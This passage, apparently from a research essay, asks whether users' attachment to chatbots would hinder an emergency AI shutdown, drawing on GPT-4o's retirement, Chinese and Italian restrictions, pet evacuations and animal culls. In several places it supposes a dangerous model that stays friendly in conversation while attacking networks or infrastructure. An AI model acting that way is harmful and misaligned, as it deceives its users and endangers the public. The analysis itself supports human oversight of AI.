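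Evidence from other companion services supports the point about reversibility. In *"Death" of a Chatbot*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026) analysed about 800 Reddit posts about companions that had changed or disappeared. People who thought they could reverse the loss kept trying to fix it. One user kept feeding old conversations into a chatbot to recreate a companion, knowing it would fail, and described being unable to stop. People who thought the loss was final tended to look back on the relationship and accept that it was over. The pattern is loose, since a table in the paper lists repeated repair attempts even for some losses that users considered final. Still, it resembles what Laurin and colleagues found about traffic laws, which makes it more plausible that resistance to a shutdown would depend on how final it looked as well as on how attached people were.

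### Would each reason survive an emergency?

A person who believed the warning would still care about their companion, but might put other people's safety first. However, users may not apply the warning to their own companion. Poonsiriwong and colleagues found that many people thought of the companion as separate from the company and the software that ran it. When an update changed the companion's behaviour, they described it as possessed or "trapped behind the Safety Layer", and some asked how to get round the restrictions. Such a user could agree that OpenAI's system was dangerous and still regard the companion as innocent, or even as another victim.

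This way of thinking may be less common among ChatGPT users, because 84% of the posts from which the researchers drew most of their sample came from a forum for Character.AI, a companion service. When people thought the companion itself had changed, they seldom tried to restore the old one, which could help in an emergency. An AI that visibly turned on its users might lose their loyalty quickly, but one that stayed kind in conversation while doing harm elsewhere would give them no such reason to abandon it.

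For people who use a chatbot as a tool, an emergency shutdown would be more disruptive than GPT-4o's retirement was. GPT-4o's users could switch to GPT-5, even if they disliked it, while a shutdown might stop a company's customer service or programming and leave no replacement. But these users should also be easier to satisfy. In the Reddit posts, people who treated a chatbot as a tool complained about the service, were open to alternatives and rarely saw the loss as permanent. They would probably accept a shutdown if another model could do the job and push hard for a restart otherwise.

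Lai's 13% may understate how much this group matters, because people who can switch tools have little reason to join a hashtag campaign. They may also have more influence over the company. In February 2026, among ChatGPT customers, only businesses and educational institutions got extra time with GPT-4o.

An emergency shutdown would remove users' choice completely. If the pattern in the posts Lai studied carried over, more users would complain about their rights. But most people accept some limits on a right to choose, and a customer could claim a right to pick a model without claiming a right to pick one that endangers other people. The retirement of GPT-4o doesn't show whether users would make that distinction, because OpenAI's announcement did not call the model dangerous.

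People who accepted the distinction could still object to how OpenAI had acted. Of the posts in Wu's sample that made a demand, 46% called on the company to explain major changes, respond to users or accept responsibility, slightly more than the 42% that asked for access to GPT-4o. After an emergency shutdown, OpenAI could meet many of the demands for explanation and accountability by publishing its evidence and letting outsiders examine it. It could not give users advance notice, which was among the demands for a fair transition made in 12% of these posts.

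The complaint about poor substitutes is harder to judge, because users and researchers may mean different things by a good substitute. In *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) compared GPT-4o with two newer OpenAI models, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini. They ran each model five times through 14 scripted conversations on subjects such as grief, panic attacks and suicidal thoughts. Average empathy scores were almost identical, at 8.73 out of 10 for GPT-4o and 8.83 for GPT-5-mini. GPT-5-mini was better at recognising a crisis, scoring 9.20 against GPT-4o's 8.41, but slightly worse at avoiding unsafe advice.

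Users may have noticed a real difference that the test missed. Another language model did the scoring, on a platform owned by the researchers' company, and the scores were so close to the maximum that a change in warmth would be hard to detect. The test also used GPT-5-mini, a smaller model than the GPT-5 that replaced GPT-4o for paying users. OpenAI accepted that some people preferred GPT-4o's conversational style.

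GPT-4o had a fault that users were unlikely to notice. In a scenario about a minor who self-harmed, it scored 3.6 for recognising the crisis early in the conversation, while GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8. Someone who valued GPT-4o for company and never had such a crisis would have seen only its warmth. Users did not resist the withdrawal of the flattering update in April 2025, but they could see that fault for themselves. In an emergency, a model that was helping to attack computer networks could seem normal to the people chatting with it, so they would have to take someone else's word for the danger.

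Supporters have already objected to changes that OpenAI introduced for safety. About 21% of the posts that made a demand opposed interventions in the model's behaviour, which include switching sensitive conversations to another model. The most common reasons in these posts were that the alternatives were inadequate (39%) and that GPT-4o gave better answers (30%). Only 12% cited trust or a relationship. Many of these users might accept a safety measure that worked better, although the category also covers ordinary technical changes and Wu has not yet checked its reliability. In an emergency, there might be no time to improve the replacement, or no replacement at all.

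Distrust of OpenAI could undermine a warning more than any other objection, since the company might well be the first to announce the danger. Wu found that the most common subject in the posts, at 15%, was OpenAI's response to the dispute and whether users could trust the company. Critics could point to OpenAI's own conduct. At the launch of GPT-5, it asked GPT-4o to write its own eulogy. In November 2025, a member of its technical staff who posts as roon wrote that "4o is an insufficiently aligned model and I hope it dies soon". The first half of that sentence is a safety concern, but GPT-4o's supporters could easily take the second half as proof that the writer simply despised the model.

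A company that had retired popular models to save money would have trouble persuading the same customers that it had now found a real danger. Confirmation from somebody without a commercial interest would help. So would avoiding insults to users, since 13% of the posts that made demands objected to portrayals of supporters as addicted, deluded or fake. GPT-4o's supporters were unusual in trusting the model while distrusting the company that made it. Among the wider public, distrust of AI companies might instead make people readier to believe that one of them has built something dangerous.

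### Does attachment leave regulators less time?

Naito has only indirect evidence that attachment shortens the time available to act. Naito sorted posts by subject, such as attachment, insults or performance, but did not measure whether the people who wrote them would accept a safety order.

Naito also compares the loss of GPT-4o with three earlier episodes. Users complained mainly about performance, creative limits or cost after the image generator Stable Diffusion added safety filters and after the move from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. When the companion service Replika changed its role-play in 2023, users complained of broken relationships, as GPT-4o users later did. The comparison suggests that attachment affects what people complain about. It is weaker evidence that attachment makes a change harder to carry out, because the episodes differed in many other ways and Naito rated them by judgement.

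Later events support a weaker version of the claim. OpenAI gave in within days in August 2025, as Naito would expect, but it kept the safety switching it introduced in September and retired GPT-4o the following February. Users' attachment may have helped delay the company by six months, but OpenAI was still able to act. The weaker version is still worrying because a six-month delay, though tolerable for an ordinary retirement, could be disastrous in an emergency.

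Naito recommends measuring attachment before and during a model's release, giving clear notice of retirements and letting old and new versions overlap briefly. Only the measuring would be much use in an emergency, because a company would have to do the rest in advance. A better way to test the claim would be to ask attached and unattached users about the same shutdown, randomly varying whether the stated reason was low use, harm to some users or danger to the public. Naito's concern about regulators would be well founded if attached users objected just as strongly whatever the reason. But if their objections fell sharply once other people were in danger, the GPT-4o protests would be a poor guide to how they would behave in an emergency.

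## What happened when governments ordered chatbots restricted?

In the three best-documented cases of governments restricting popular chatbots, no company openly defied the regulator and users did not get an official order lifted. China's rules on companion services led ByteDance and Alibaba to close popular features in July 2026. In early 2023, Italy's data protection authority restricted the companion app Replika and then ChatGPT. Many users looked for ways around the restrictions, and some found them. Users who protested won back only a Replika feature that the Italian authority had not told the company to remove.

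### China's rules on human-like AI

Five Chinese government bodies, including the internet regulator, issued the rules on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. The rules cover AI services that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and manner of speaking to provide ongoing emotional interaction. They do not cover customer service, work assistants, education or research unless these involve such interaction.

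The rules allow AI companions for adults and ban virtual partners and virtual relatives only for minors. The full text, in a Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa (2026), forbids providers from pandering to users so much that they become dependent or addicted and their real relationships suffer. Providers may not manipulate users' emotions to push them into unreasonable decisions, and may not make replacing social contact a goal of the service. Another article encourages companion services for old people.

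The fines are small for companies of this size. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) puts them at up to about $15,000 for serious violations or refusing to make corrections, and up to about $30,000 if the violation harms someone's life or health. But officials can also order a provider to stop the service, which would cost it far more.

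ByteDance's chatbot, Doubao, had 382 million monthly users in June, according to Sixth Tone's *China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026). Users could build characters with their own personalities and voices, often based on celebrities, game characters or former partners. On 3 July Doubao announced that this feature would close on 15 July. Alibaba's Qwen made a similar announcement the next day. It planned to disable humanlike and user-made characters on 10 July and the rest of the feature by 15 July, as *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* (2026) reports. Tencent had removed a similar feature from its Yuanbao assistant in June.

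Qwen's users lost their characters' settings and old conversations immediately. Doubao's users could no longer talk to their characters after 15 July, but they could view and save the records until 15 October. Sixth Tone describes these three months as a grace period for moving characters to Maoxiang, a ByteDance app devoted to AI characters. Doubao itself seems to have promised less. According to the summary of its notice in IT之家's *豆包智能体将于7月15日下线，官方建议提前完成备份* (2026), Doubao told users that they could create new characters in Maoxiang and advised them to back up anything important with screenshots or exported text.

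The companies closed more than the rules required. A reporter who tried several dedicated companion apps in August found EVE, MoMood and others still running (钟, 2026, *给“AI陪伴”划定安全边界*). Adults had to enter their name, identity card number and an emergency contact's phone number. Analysts told Beijing News that the big platforms were isolating a risk and had not given up on companion characters for good (*告别“赛博恋人”？新规为AI情感陪伴戴紧箍*, 2026).

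General-purpose chatbots are particularly hard to classify under these rules. According to *从“功能漂移”到“成本倒逼”* (张, 2026), the test is whether the core service aims to build and maintain an emotional relationship, but people also use general-purpose chatbots for comfort. ByteDance and Alibaba probably found it safer to remove the characters than to argue about which ones encouraged dependence.

Doubao attributed the closure to a product adjustment and did not mention safety. The regulator had given its reasons separately, including harm to minors and threats to people's lives and health. So although the legal change was justified by a claim of danger, the notice users saw in the app looked like one for an ordinary retirement.

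### What Chinese users did

Doubao gave users 12 days' warning and Qwen gave them six. *你的聊天“搭子”即将下线，AI情感陪伴产品断连倒计时* (刘, 任 and 陈, 2026) described a silent mass migration as people tried to save characters they had spent a year or two shaping.

Many users grieved. Li Linlin, who had exchanged about 700,000 words with an AI boyfriend over two years, cried for days and compared the loss to being "forced to be separated by our parents". ABC News' *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026), an Associated Press report from August, also describes a flood of complaints, people uninstalling the apps in protest, and a social media campaign urging users to call the authorities and the companies.

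One of Sixth Tone's interviewees, surnamed Chen, had modelled a Doubao character on her former boyfriend and exchanged more than 35,000 messages with it. When the feature closed, she joined a rights-protection group, moved her data to Maoxiang and paid to create another version on a third platform. None of the copies felt the same, and she said she would gladly pay Doubao to reopen the feature.

A copy is likely to disappoint because old conversations are only part of what makes a character. 爱范儿's *当一家 AI 陪伴公司死去* (2026) explains that the character's written profile, the underlying model, the system that selects memories and the safety settings all shape what it says. Another model given the same chat log may therefore answer differently.

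Not all of these users rejected the government's authority. A postgraduate in Kunming, who had talked to her character for more than five hours a day, told Sixth Tone that she understood the business and regulatory reasons but objected to how bluntly the platform had ended the relationship. Others doubted the official motive. The Associated Press reported that many suspected the government wanted women to spend less time with virtual partners and have more children.

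The protests did not bring the features back. In mid-October 爱范儿 reminded Doubao's users that they would soon lose their data, on the date announced in July. By 26 November, *完善拟人化互动服务的权利保障方案* (崔, 2026), a commentary in the newspaper Legal Daily, was proposing improvements to the rules, including clearer information about what a service can do, controls over its emotional intensity, and an easy way to leave. These measures would protect users from companies that exploit attachment, which is nearly the opposite of what the bereaved users had asked for.

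It is unclear how many people resisted. On 15 July, Beijing News found 344 complaints about AI characters on a consumer complaints site, a tiny number compared with Doubao's user base. But the complaints it described were about paid features and altered characters in other apps, so the total doesn't measure protest against the closures. Press interviews, by contrast, overrepresent opposition because reporters looked for people who were upset.

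China is also a poor place to measure how much people would resist if they were free to organise. The authorities censor online discussion and restrict independent campaigns, so some users who objected may have stayed quiet. Others could switch to a companion app that was still open, which made the closures easier to bear than a complete ban. The closures show that a government can make companies withdraw something many people love and stick to that decision for months, but they are much weaker evidence that users accepted the reasons.

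### Replika in Italy

On 2 February 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered Luka, the American company behind the chatbot Replika, to stop processing Italian users' personal data. The Garante was worried about children and emotionally fragile people. Replika had no real age check, and the Garante considered some of its replies unsuitable for minors. It also said Luka lacked a valid legal basis for using children's data.

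At about the same time, Luka removed erotic role-play from Replika worldwide. The Garante had not ordered this, and it had no authority over what an American company offered adults in the United States. Luka's chief executive, Eugenia Kuyda, denied that the Italian decision had prompted the change. She told Reuters that she had wanted to set safety and ethical standards (Tong, *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?*, 2023). The timing makes some influence plausible, but the order and the worldwide change were separate decisions.

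Users reacted mainly to the worldwide change. Companions that had been affectionate for years now rejected sexual advances, and many people felt that a different character had replaced their partner. Moderators of the Replika forum on Reddit posted links to suicide prevention services. In late March, about seven weeks after the Garante's order, Luka let people who had joined before 1 February return to the earlier version, but did not offer this to newer users.

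In *Lessons from an App Update at Replika AI*, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) found that the change led users to believe theirs was no longer the same companion. This belief predicted how much they mourned and how much less they valued the "new" companion than the old one, and experiments supported the same explanation. In further studies, users of companion apps said they felt closer to their companion than to their best human friend and expected to mourn its loss more than that of various other products.

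The Replika case suggests that a safety reason may not stop users from resisting a change. Kuyda gave one, but users fought the change anyway, and the company largely gave in to those who had lost something. However, she was asking them to accept a company's view of what was proper between an adult and a chatbot, and they had little reason to think anyone else would be harmed.

In 2025 the Garante fined Luka €5 million, partly because it had no age check and no legal basis for using people's data. Users had recovered what the company was free to give back, but their success had no visible effect on the regulator's case.

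The study also suggests that restricting a chatbot is not always gentler than shutting it down. Luka left the companions running, with their names and memories, but many users still felt they had lost them. In an emergency, officials might be able to calm people by removing a dangerous ability while keeping the chatbot available, if that ability had nothing to do with the companion's personality. But replacing the underlying model could cause much the same grief as taking the companion away.

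### Italy's block on ChatGPT

The Garante next acted against ChatGPT, a tool that people used for work. On 31 March 2023 it announced a block, saying that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a huge scale to train its models and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked visitors from Italy the next day. ChatGPT returned on 28 April, after OpenAI had published more information about its use of data, given people a way to object to that use and started asking users to confirm their age.

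In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), Monash University economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky measured the block's effect on programmers. They tracked 8,193 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, including 1,786 in Italy and the rest in Austria and France. They compared how the two groups' activity changed from the Monday and Tuesday before the block to the same weekdays after it.

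Among users who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of publishing a new software release on a given day fell by 1.2 percentage points, about half the average of 2.4%. The drop disappeared over the next three working days. Users who listed no organisation showed no clear effect.

Releases are rare, so the fall by half amounts to only about two dozen missing releases among roughly 960 Italians over two days. The margin of error runs from a fall of about 10% to one of about 90%. Three broader measures of GitHub activity showed no reliable change, although programmers could have kept busy while producing less that was ready to publish.

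Later studies make the size and even the direction of the effect uncertain. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), a larger study by the same economists, found that experienced programmers did worse on routine tasks but that less experienced ones briefly produced more and better work. *Beyond Code* (2025) estimated an 8.7% fall in productivity during the first week. Some programmers had come to depend on ChatGPT and complained online that it was essential to their day. But the economic damage was modest, at least in 2023, when the tool was only a few months old.

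The evidence on evasion is clearer. Many people began looking for a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country. Kreitmeir and Raschky compared Italian searches with those elsewhere in the European Union, on a scale from 0 to 100. On the first working day after the block, Italian VPN searches were 52 points higher than the economists would have expected without it, and they averaged 21 points higher over the week.

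Use of Tor, a network that hides its users' locations, also rose. About 9% more Italians connected that week through its unlisted entry points, which are harder for websites and censors to recognise. Use of the ordinary entry points hardly changed.

Kreitmeir and Raschky think programmers lost two days setting up these tools and then went back to work as before. That explanation fits the pattern, but their data do not link the searches to the programmers' work. The searches came from internet users in general, and a search for a VPN does not prove that somebody used one to reach ChatGPT. Programmers could also have postponed their releases for a few days or turned to other tools. *Beyond Code* repeats its analysis for the first week alone, because later weeks would include more people who had got round the block.

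Most of these people probably did not think they were being very defiant. The order applied to OpenAI, not its users, and the alleged danger was to the users' own data. Some may also have thought the block unreasonable. Italy's deputy prime minister, Matteo Salvini, publicly called it disproportionate, and public disagreement among officials gives users an easy excuse to ignore a restriction.

### Orders bind companies more easily than users

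| | China, 2026 | Replika, 2023 | ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger alleged | Emotional dependence, harm to minors and to users' health | Harm to minors and fragile people, misuse of data | Misuse of personal data, no age check |
| What users lost | Custom characters in several big apps | Erotic role-play worldwide, by Luka's choice | All of ChatGPT |
| Substitute | Dedicated companion apps | The altered companion, or rival apps | Other AI tools |
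| Notice | Three months from the government, 6 to 12 days from the companies | None for the role-play | One day |
| Protest | Complaints, uninstalling, calls to officials | Intense, much of it on Reddit | Complaints online |
| Evasion | Copying characters to other apps | Moving to rival apps | VPNs, and some use of Tor |
| Outcome | No return of the features; rules still in force in late November | Role-play back for earlier users after about seven weeks | Access back after four weeks, once OpenAI made changes |

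Protest seems to have been less effective when a government backed the restriction. OpenAI restored GPT-4o within days when only its customers objected to the retirement, and Luka restored role-play within weeks. ChatGPT's return to Italy depended on satisfying the Garante, so angry users had much less to gain by pressuring OpenAI. In China, users could telephone both the company and the authorities, but neither changed its position. Three cases cannot separate the effect of the law from other differences, including the political system, but they suggest that a company is harder to pressure when it has a regulator behind it than when it acts alone.

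Companies may also go further than officials ask. ByteDance and Alibaba closed characters that adults could legally have kept, and Luka changed its product in countries where the Garante had no power. These cases are some evidence that a popular AI company would not use its users' objections as an excuse to refuse an order. They are weaker evidence about a real emergency, because dropping a feature or leaving one country for a month costs a large company little. Halting its main model everywhere could cost it most of its income, which would give it a strong motive to encourage the protesters.

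People in Italy could use VPNs to get around the block because ChatGPT was still running elsewhere. A VPN only changes where a user appears to be, so it is useless once the company has stopped the model on all its servers. A national block would therefore be a poor way to contain a dangerous system, because the model would keep running and the block would keep out only people in that country who did not look for a workaround.

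Most of the Chinese users, by contrast, were trying to preserve a character and were willing to move it to another model. If the second model is safe, this evasion does no harm in an emergency and might even ease the pressure on the company. It becomes dangerous if the halted model's weights are already public, because users disappointed by other models could then run the original.

None of the three restrictions was the kind of emergency measure that people concerned about dangerous AI have in mind. The Garante acted urgently, but nobody expected a catastrophe if ChatGPT stayed online for a few more days. The Chinese companies had three months to prepare. In China, the alleged harm was also partly users' attachment to the chatbots, so users who accepted the official reason had to accept that their own relationship was unhealthy. People may find that harder to admit than a fault in a computer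 system.

In all three cases the regulators mainly wanted to protect users and their children. An adult could reply that the relationship was private, or that the risk to their data was theirs to take. Neither reply would apply to an AI that was attacking hospitals or power grids.

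## Do fear and official orders override attachment in other emergencies?

Fear and official orders have often overridden attachment, but less reliably when people could not see the danger or had time to organise. No government has yet shut down a popular AI model to prevent a disaster, so the evidence comes from analogous cases. These are pet owners who had to flee floods and storms, two culls of animals that officials thought might spread disease, and websites that shut out their users because of a security flaw.

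### How a warning becomes action

A warning changes what people do only if it reaches them, they believe it, they think it applies to them, and they can act on it. Attachment can interfere with any of the last three. A dog owner may doubt the forecast because leaving would be painful, assume the water will stop short of their street, or believe the warning but stay because no shelter will take the dog.

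Research on hurricanes best supports the reassuring view that fear and official orders override attachment. *Who Leaves and Who Stays?* (Huang, Lindell and Prater, 2016) combined 38 studies of responses to real hurricane warnings with 11 studies of how people expected to respond to imaginary ones. Official warnings consistently made people more likely to leave, as did the expectation of severe harm to themselves, the sight of the approaching storm and the behaviour of other people.

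Who gives the warning also matters. Evidence Aid's *Predictors for evacuation prior to disasters caused by natural hazards* summarises a review of 83 articles, 71 of them from the United States. The review found that the credibility of the source and the strength of the government's order both influenced whether people left. A company that many of its users distrust would have more trouble persuading them to accept an emergency shutdown.

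People also judge for themselves whether a warning applies to them. A team including Roxane Cohen Silver, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, surveyed more than 1,600 Floridians in the 60 hours before Hurricane Irma struck in 2017, and again some weeks later. In the early results, people's own sense of risk best predicted whether they left, and for some it did not match the official map of dangerous areas. *What predicts hurricane evacuation decisions?* used an imaginary hurricane and found that the strongest predictors were the beliefs that leaving would reduce the harm and that one could get hurt by staying.

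Both of those beliefs are about one's own safety, so hurricanes are an imperfect guide to AI. A model attacking a power grid might threaten most of its users only indirectly, and no user could escape the danger by closing the app. Fear might therefore influence them less than it influences people in a storm's path. But obeying an evacuation order is much harder than going along with an emergency shutdown, because evacuees have to pack and leave home, while users only have to put up with the company stopping the model.

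Another difference is that people can become attached to a chatbot but not to a hurricane. The studies of pet owners are a closer comparison, because the owners had to weigh danger against an animal they loved.

### People who would not leave their pets

*Human and Pet-related Risk Factors for Household Evacuation Failure* (Heath, Kass and colleagues, 2001) reports a telephone survey of 397 households in Yuba County, California, six months after floods in January 1997. Officials had advised residents to leave, then ordered them out the next day when a levee broke. Among households with a dog or cat, 20.9% failed to leave, compared with 16.3% of those without. If pets caused the whole difference, they kept 46 of every 1,000 pet-owning households at home. But a gap at least this large would appear by chance about one time in nine if pets had no effect.

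Other survey results make chance a less convincing explanation. The more pets a household had, the more likely it was to stay. Many of the failures to leave also had practical causes, such as having an outdoor dog or no cat carrier. These owners might have been willing to leave if someone had helped them take the animal.

Children had a larger effect, in the opposite direction. The odds of staying were 0.4 times as high in households with children as in those without (margin of error 0.2 to 0.8). Among pet owners, the odds of staying were 1.3 times as high in households without children. People seem more willing to give way when their refusal would hurt someone else, which is encouraging for an emergency in which an AI system endangers others. However, these were people's own children, and an AI system's victims might be strangers.

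Between 150,000 and 200,000 people did not evacuate for Hurricane Katrina, which flooded New Orleans in 2005, according to Michigan Public's *A lesson learned after pets were left behind in Hurricane Katrina* (2025). The Fritz Institute, a disaster relief nonprofit, polled survivors in the following months. Of those who had stayed, 44% gave a pet as a reason, according to Faunalytics' *Katrina Survey Reveals Inadequate Immediate Relief Provided To The Vulnerable*. Another 28% cited a lack of resources, and most of this group had nowhere else to go.

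Some of that 44% would have stayed home even without a pet. Faunalytics' *Pet Ownership And Evacuation Prior To Hurricane Irene* describes a survey of 90 pet owners and 27 people without pets who lived under mandatory evacuation orders in 2011. The owners were not significantly more likely to have stayed, yet many of those who stayed blamed the difficulty of moving their pet. With only 27 people for comparison, the survey could easily have missed an effect as small as the one in Yuba County. Still, it shows why people's own explanations are a poor measure of what attachment causes, and the same caution applies to posts about GPT-4o.

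After Hurricane Katrina, American lawmakers tried to spare people from having to choose between their safety and their pets. The Pets Evacuation and Transportation Standards Act of October 2006 requires states to include pets in their evacuation plans if they want federal disaster aid. Its sponsors proposed it less than a month after the storm, according to Penn Current's *The tie between pets and people in disasters* (2012). However, Faunalytics reports that a study of the Hurricane Ike evacuation, one of the first mass evacuations after the law passed, found that the law had not affected pet owners' decisions. Owners may not have known about the plans.

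People who obey an evacuation order may still act on their attachment afterward. *Epidemiologic features of pet evacuation failure in a rapid-onset disaster* (2001) reports a survey of 241 households with pets after a chemical spill that left residents only a few hours to get out. Of the 122 households that left their pets behind, 98 later tried to rescue them.

Residents evacuated from Weyauwega, Wisconsin, went back illegally for their pets, at considerable risk to themselves. Four days after the evacuation, officials organised a pet rescue with National Guard armoured vehicles, which also put the rescuers in danger, according to *Providing for Pets During Disasters*.

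These owners were frightened enough to leave within hours, but within days their attachment had changed what the authorities did. An AI shutdown could easily follow the same course. Users might accept it on the first day, when the news was frightening, then press for the model's return as soon as the immediate danger seemed over.

In all these cases the pet was another potential victim, so owners had no reason to defend the source of the danger. A dangerous chatbot would be harder for its users to give up, because the thing they loved would itself be the alleged threat. Officials face the same problem when they order the killing of infected animals.

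### Hong Kong's hamsters

In January 2022 Hong Kong was still trying to eliminate Covid-19 when a pet shop worker caught the Delta variant. Tests on animals at the shop found the virus in 11 samples from hamsters. On 18 January the government announced that it would kill every animal in the shop and its warehouse, and every hamster in the 34 other shops that sold them. It also "strongly" advised people to hand over any hamster they had bought since 22 December, so that officials could kill it.

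The Agriculture, Fisheries and Conservation Department's *Hamster samples preliminarily test positive for COVID-19 virus* (2022) gives the reasons. Laboratory studies had shown that hamsters spread the virus readily among themselves, and an infected animal might look well and test negative at first. The department also said it could not isolate and keep testing so many hamsters.

Shops had to surrender their hamsters. Owners faced no penalty for keeping theirs, though health officials said they could legally force owners to surrender them, according to International Business Times' *Hong Kong Warns Animal Lovers Not To Obstruct Hamster Cull*.

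A petition against the hamster cull soon had 32,000 signatures. At the collection centre, some volunteers stopped owners from giving up about five hamsters and arranged to adopt them (The Standard, *Culling pet hamsters different to culling chickens*). The government demanded the hamsters back and reported the volunteers to the police (Agriculture, Fisheries and Conservation Department, *AFCD condemns action to stop others from surrendering hamsters*, 2022).

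Officials had killed 2,298 hamsters by 22 January. The Agriculture, Fisheries and Conservation Department announced the next day that 77 of them had come from the public, so about 97% came from businesses. Calculating the owners' rate of compliance would require knowing how many hamsters the shops had sold since 22 December. Still, the compulsory order had emptied the shops within days, while the advice to owners had brought in only a few dozen pets.

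Some owners complied because they believed the warning. A father surnamed Chan told the South China Morning Post that he did not want to risk keeping the family's hamsters or giving them to an animal group, since they might spread the virus. He said his children understood the reason.

Others could find an expert to support them. Vanessa Barrs, a veterinary scientist at City University of Hong Kong, told Hong Kong Free Press that the government had done the right thing to reduce the risk, but that pets kept at home should not be a concern. The city's leading microbiologist, who advised the government, said the cull would "avert disaster". Experts therefore disagreed more about pets at home than about animals in shops. Owners also had some reason to hesitate, because only one of the 71 surrendered hamsters that officials had tested had the virus.

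Hong Kong allowed hamster imports again in January 2023. By then an Omicron outbreak had killed around 9,000 people, and critics saw the cull as one of the harsh rules that had damaged the city, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *Hong Kong to resume hamster imports a year after mass cull* (2023). The government responded by citing research that hamsters could infect people. This didn't answer the critics' objection, because hamsters can spread a virus without it being worthwhile to kill thousands of them.

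Stopping a model on a company's servers would be like emptying the pet shops, since officials would deal with a few businesses and users could not prevent it. If the model had open weights, officials would also have to deal with copies people already had, which is more like collecting pets from their owners.

### The ostriches in British Columbia

Canadian officials had to wait much longer to kill a flock of ostriches. Universal Ostrich Farms, a family business in the village of Edgewood, had about 450 birds in December 2024, when 25 to 30 died within three weeks. The owners did not report the deaths, and the Canadian Food Inspection Agency heard of them from an anonymous caller. On 31 December, tests on two dead birds found avian influenza. Forty-one minutes later, an inspector ordered the farm to dispose of the whole flock, according to the Federal Court of Appeal's *Universal Ostrich Farms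 Inc. v. Canada (Food Inspection Agency)* (2025).

That is nearly as fast as OpenAI's 30-minute limit for pausing its agents, but the agency then took 310 days to carry out the order. The court's judgment and the case history in the Supreme Court of Canada's *Universal Ostrich Farms Inc. v. Canadian Food Inspection Agency* explain most of the delay.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2024 | The agency orders the farm to dispose of the flock by 1 February |
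| 10 January 2025 | The agency refuses to exempt any of the birds |
| Early 2025 | The Federal Court suspends the order while it hears the farm's challenge |
| 13 May | The Federal Court rejects the challenge and ends the suspension |
| Mid-2025 | An appeal judge suspends the order again |
| 21 August | The Federal Court of Appeal rejects the farm's appeal |
| 24 September | A Supreme Court judge suspends the order a third time, leaving the birds in the agency's custody |
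| 6 November | The Supreme Court declines to hear the case, and the shooting begins that evening |

The appeal judges wrote that without the first suspension the flock "would have been culled months ago". Protesters also delayed the cull, but by far less than the lawyers did. After the ruling in May, owners and supporters gathered at the farm, and the Canadian Food Inspection Agency (2025) complained on 31 May that they had held up its work.

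The farm obtained these delays without winning its case. Sara Blake (2025), in *The legal inevitability of the ostrich cull*, explains that a court reviewing a government decision in this way may not question whether the policy is wise. The appeal judges expressed "considerable sympathy" for the owners, but asked only whether the agency had acted reasonably when it made its decisions.

The delay gave the owners a better case to put to the public, because visitors could see that the birds were still alive but had no way to see an infection. The farm said that the last death from the illness was in mid-January and that the survivors seemed healthy for the rest of the year. The agency replied that an infected ostrich could look well while spreading the virus, and that the virus could mutate in ostriches in ways that made it better adapted to mammals. The judges refused to consider the flock's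 recovery because the question was what the agency had known when it gave the order.

Something similar could happen if a court or a hesitant company left a suspect AI model running while the argument continued. Every week without an incident would look like evidence that the warning had been wrong, even if the danger gave no sign in advance.

The fight also attracted people who had no bond with the birds. Supporters camped on the property for months, and figures in the Trump administration took the farm's side, according to The Canadian Press' *Ostrich farm sues for loss of dietary pill business* (2026). Global News' *The B.C. ostrich cull controversy, explained* (2025) links the dispute to vandalism and an alleged assault. Some of these people were probably angrier about government power than about the ostriches. A campaign to save a chatbot could also attract people with no attachment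 to it, so its supporters could outnumber the attached users.

The agency's reasons for killing the birds included human and animal health, but also $1.75 billion in Canadian poultry exports, which other countries might have refused if Canada had spared an infected flock. Opponents could therefore say the birds were being killed for trade. A government that halted an AI model would face a similar suspicion of commercial motives if a rival company stood to benefit.

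The owners had mixed motives too. In a video reported by CBS News (2025), the owner's daughter said her mother would lose "everything she has ever loved for 35 years". The farm has since sued the government and police over the seizure of 1,200 eggs, from which it had planned to make dietary supplements, and projects $200 million in lost revenue. No court has tested these claims, but love and money can motivate the same campaign, as they did for the GPT-4o user who had lost a "partner" in a creative business.

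When the last suspension ended, the government made resistance difficult. On 6 November the Canadian Food Inspection Agency warned that obstructing its inspectors was an offence, and the transport ministry had closed the airspace over the farm to aircraft and drones. Global News (2025) reported the first shots at about six that evening, while supporters chanted and yelled. By the next morning the flock was dead. The Canadian Food Inspection Agency's *Active operations on British Columbia ostrich farm completed* (2025) gives the official count as 314 birds.

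### Websites that shut out their users

A digital emergency in October 2026 caused much less trouble. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, reports that researchers had used AI to find a way to exploit two old flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. Operators had to install a fix before attackers reached them, and many closed their sites until they had.

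The Dutch government took down DigiD, the login for public services, and MijnOverheid, where people read official letters. Britain, Finland and France also suspended some services, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *PHP security flaws force a global reckoning over website shutdowns* (2026). Some Japanese banks went offline. TechRadar's *PHP security crisis* lists Wikimedia, which operates Wikipedia, first among the affected organisations.

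Users do not seem to have organised any campaign against these closures. People argued mostly about whether operators had overreacted. On 22 October, Constantin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* that the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempted attacks, but that German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had worked. Dutch journalists asked whether their country had accepted needless disruption. On 3 December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the episode had been a real emergency or "mass hysteria".

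These closures are a good precedent for stopping a service that people use as a tool. Operators acted first and explained afterwards, and people waited. But the closures were short, and the same site came back. They also protected the site from an outside attacker, so people who loved Wikipedia had good reason to approve. In an emergency AI shutdown, users would instead be told that their own chatbot was the attacker.

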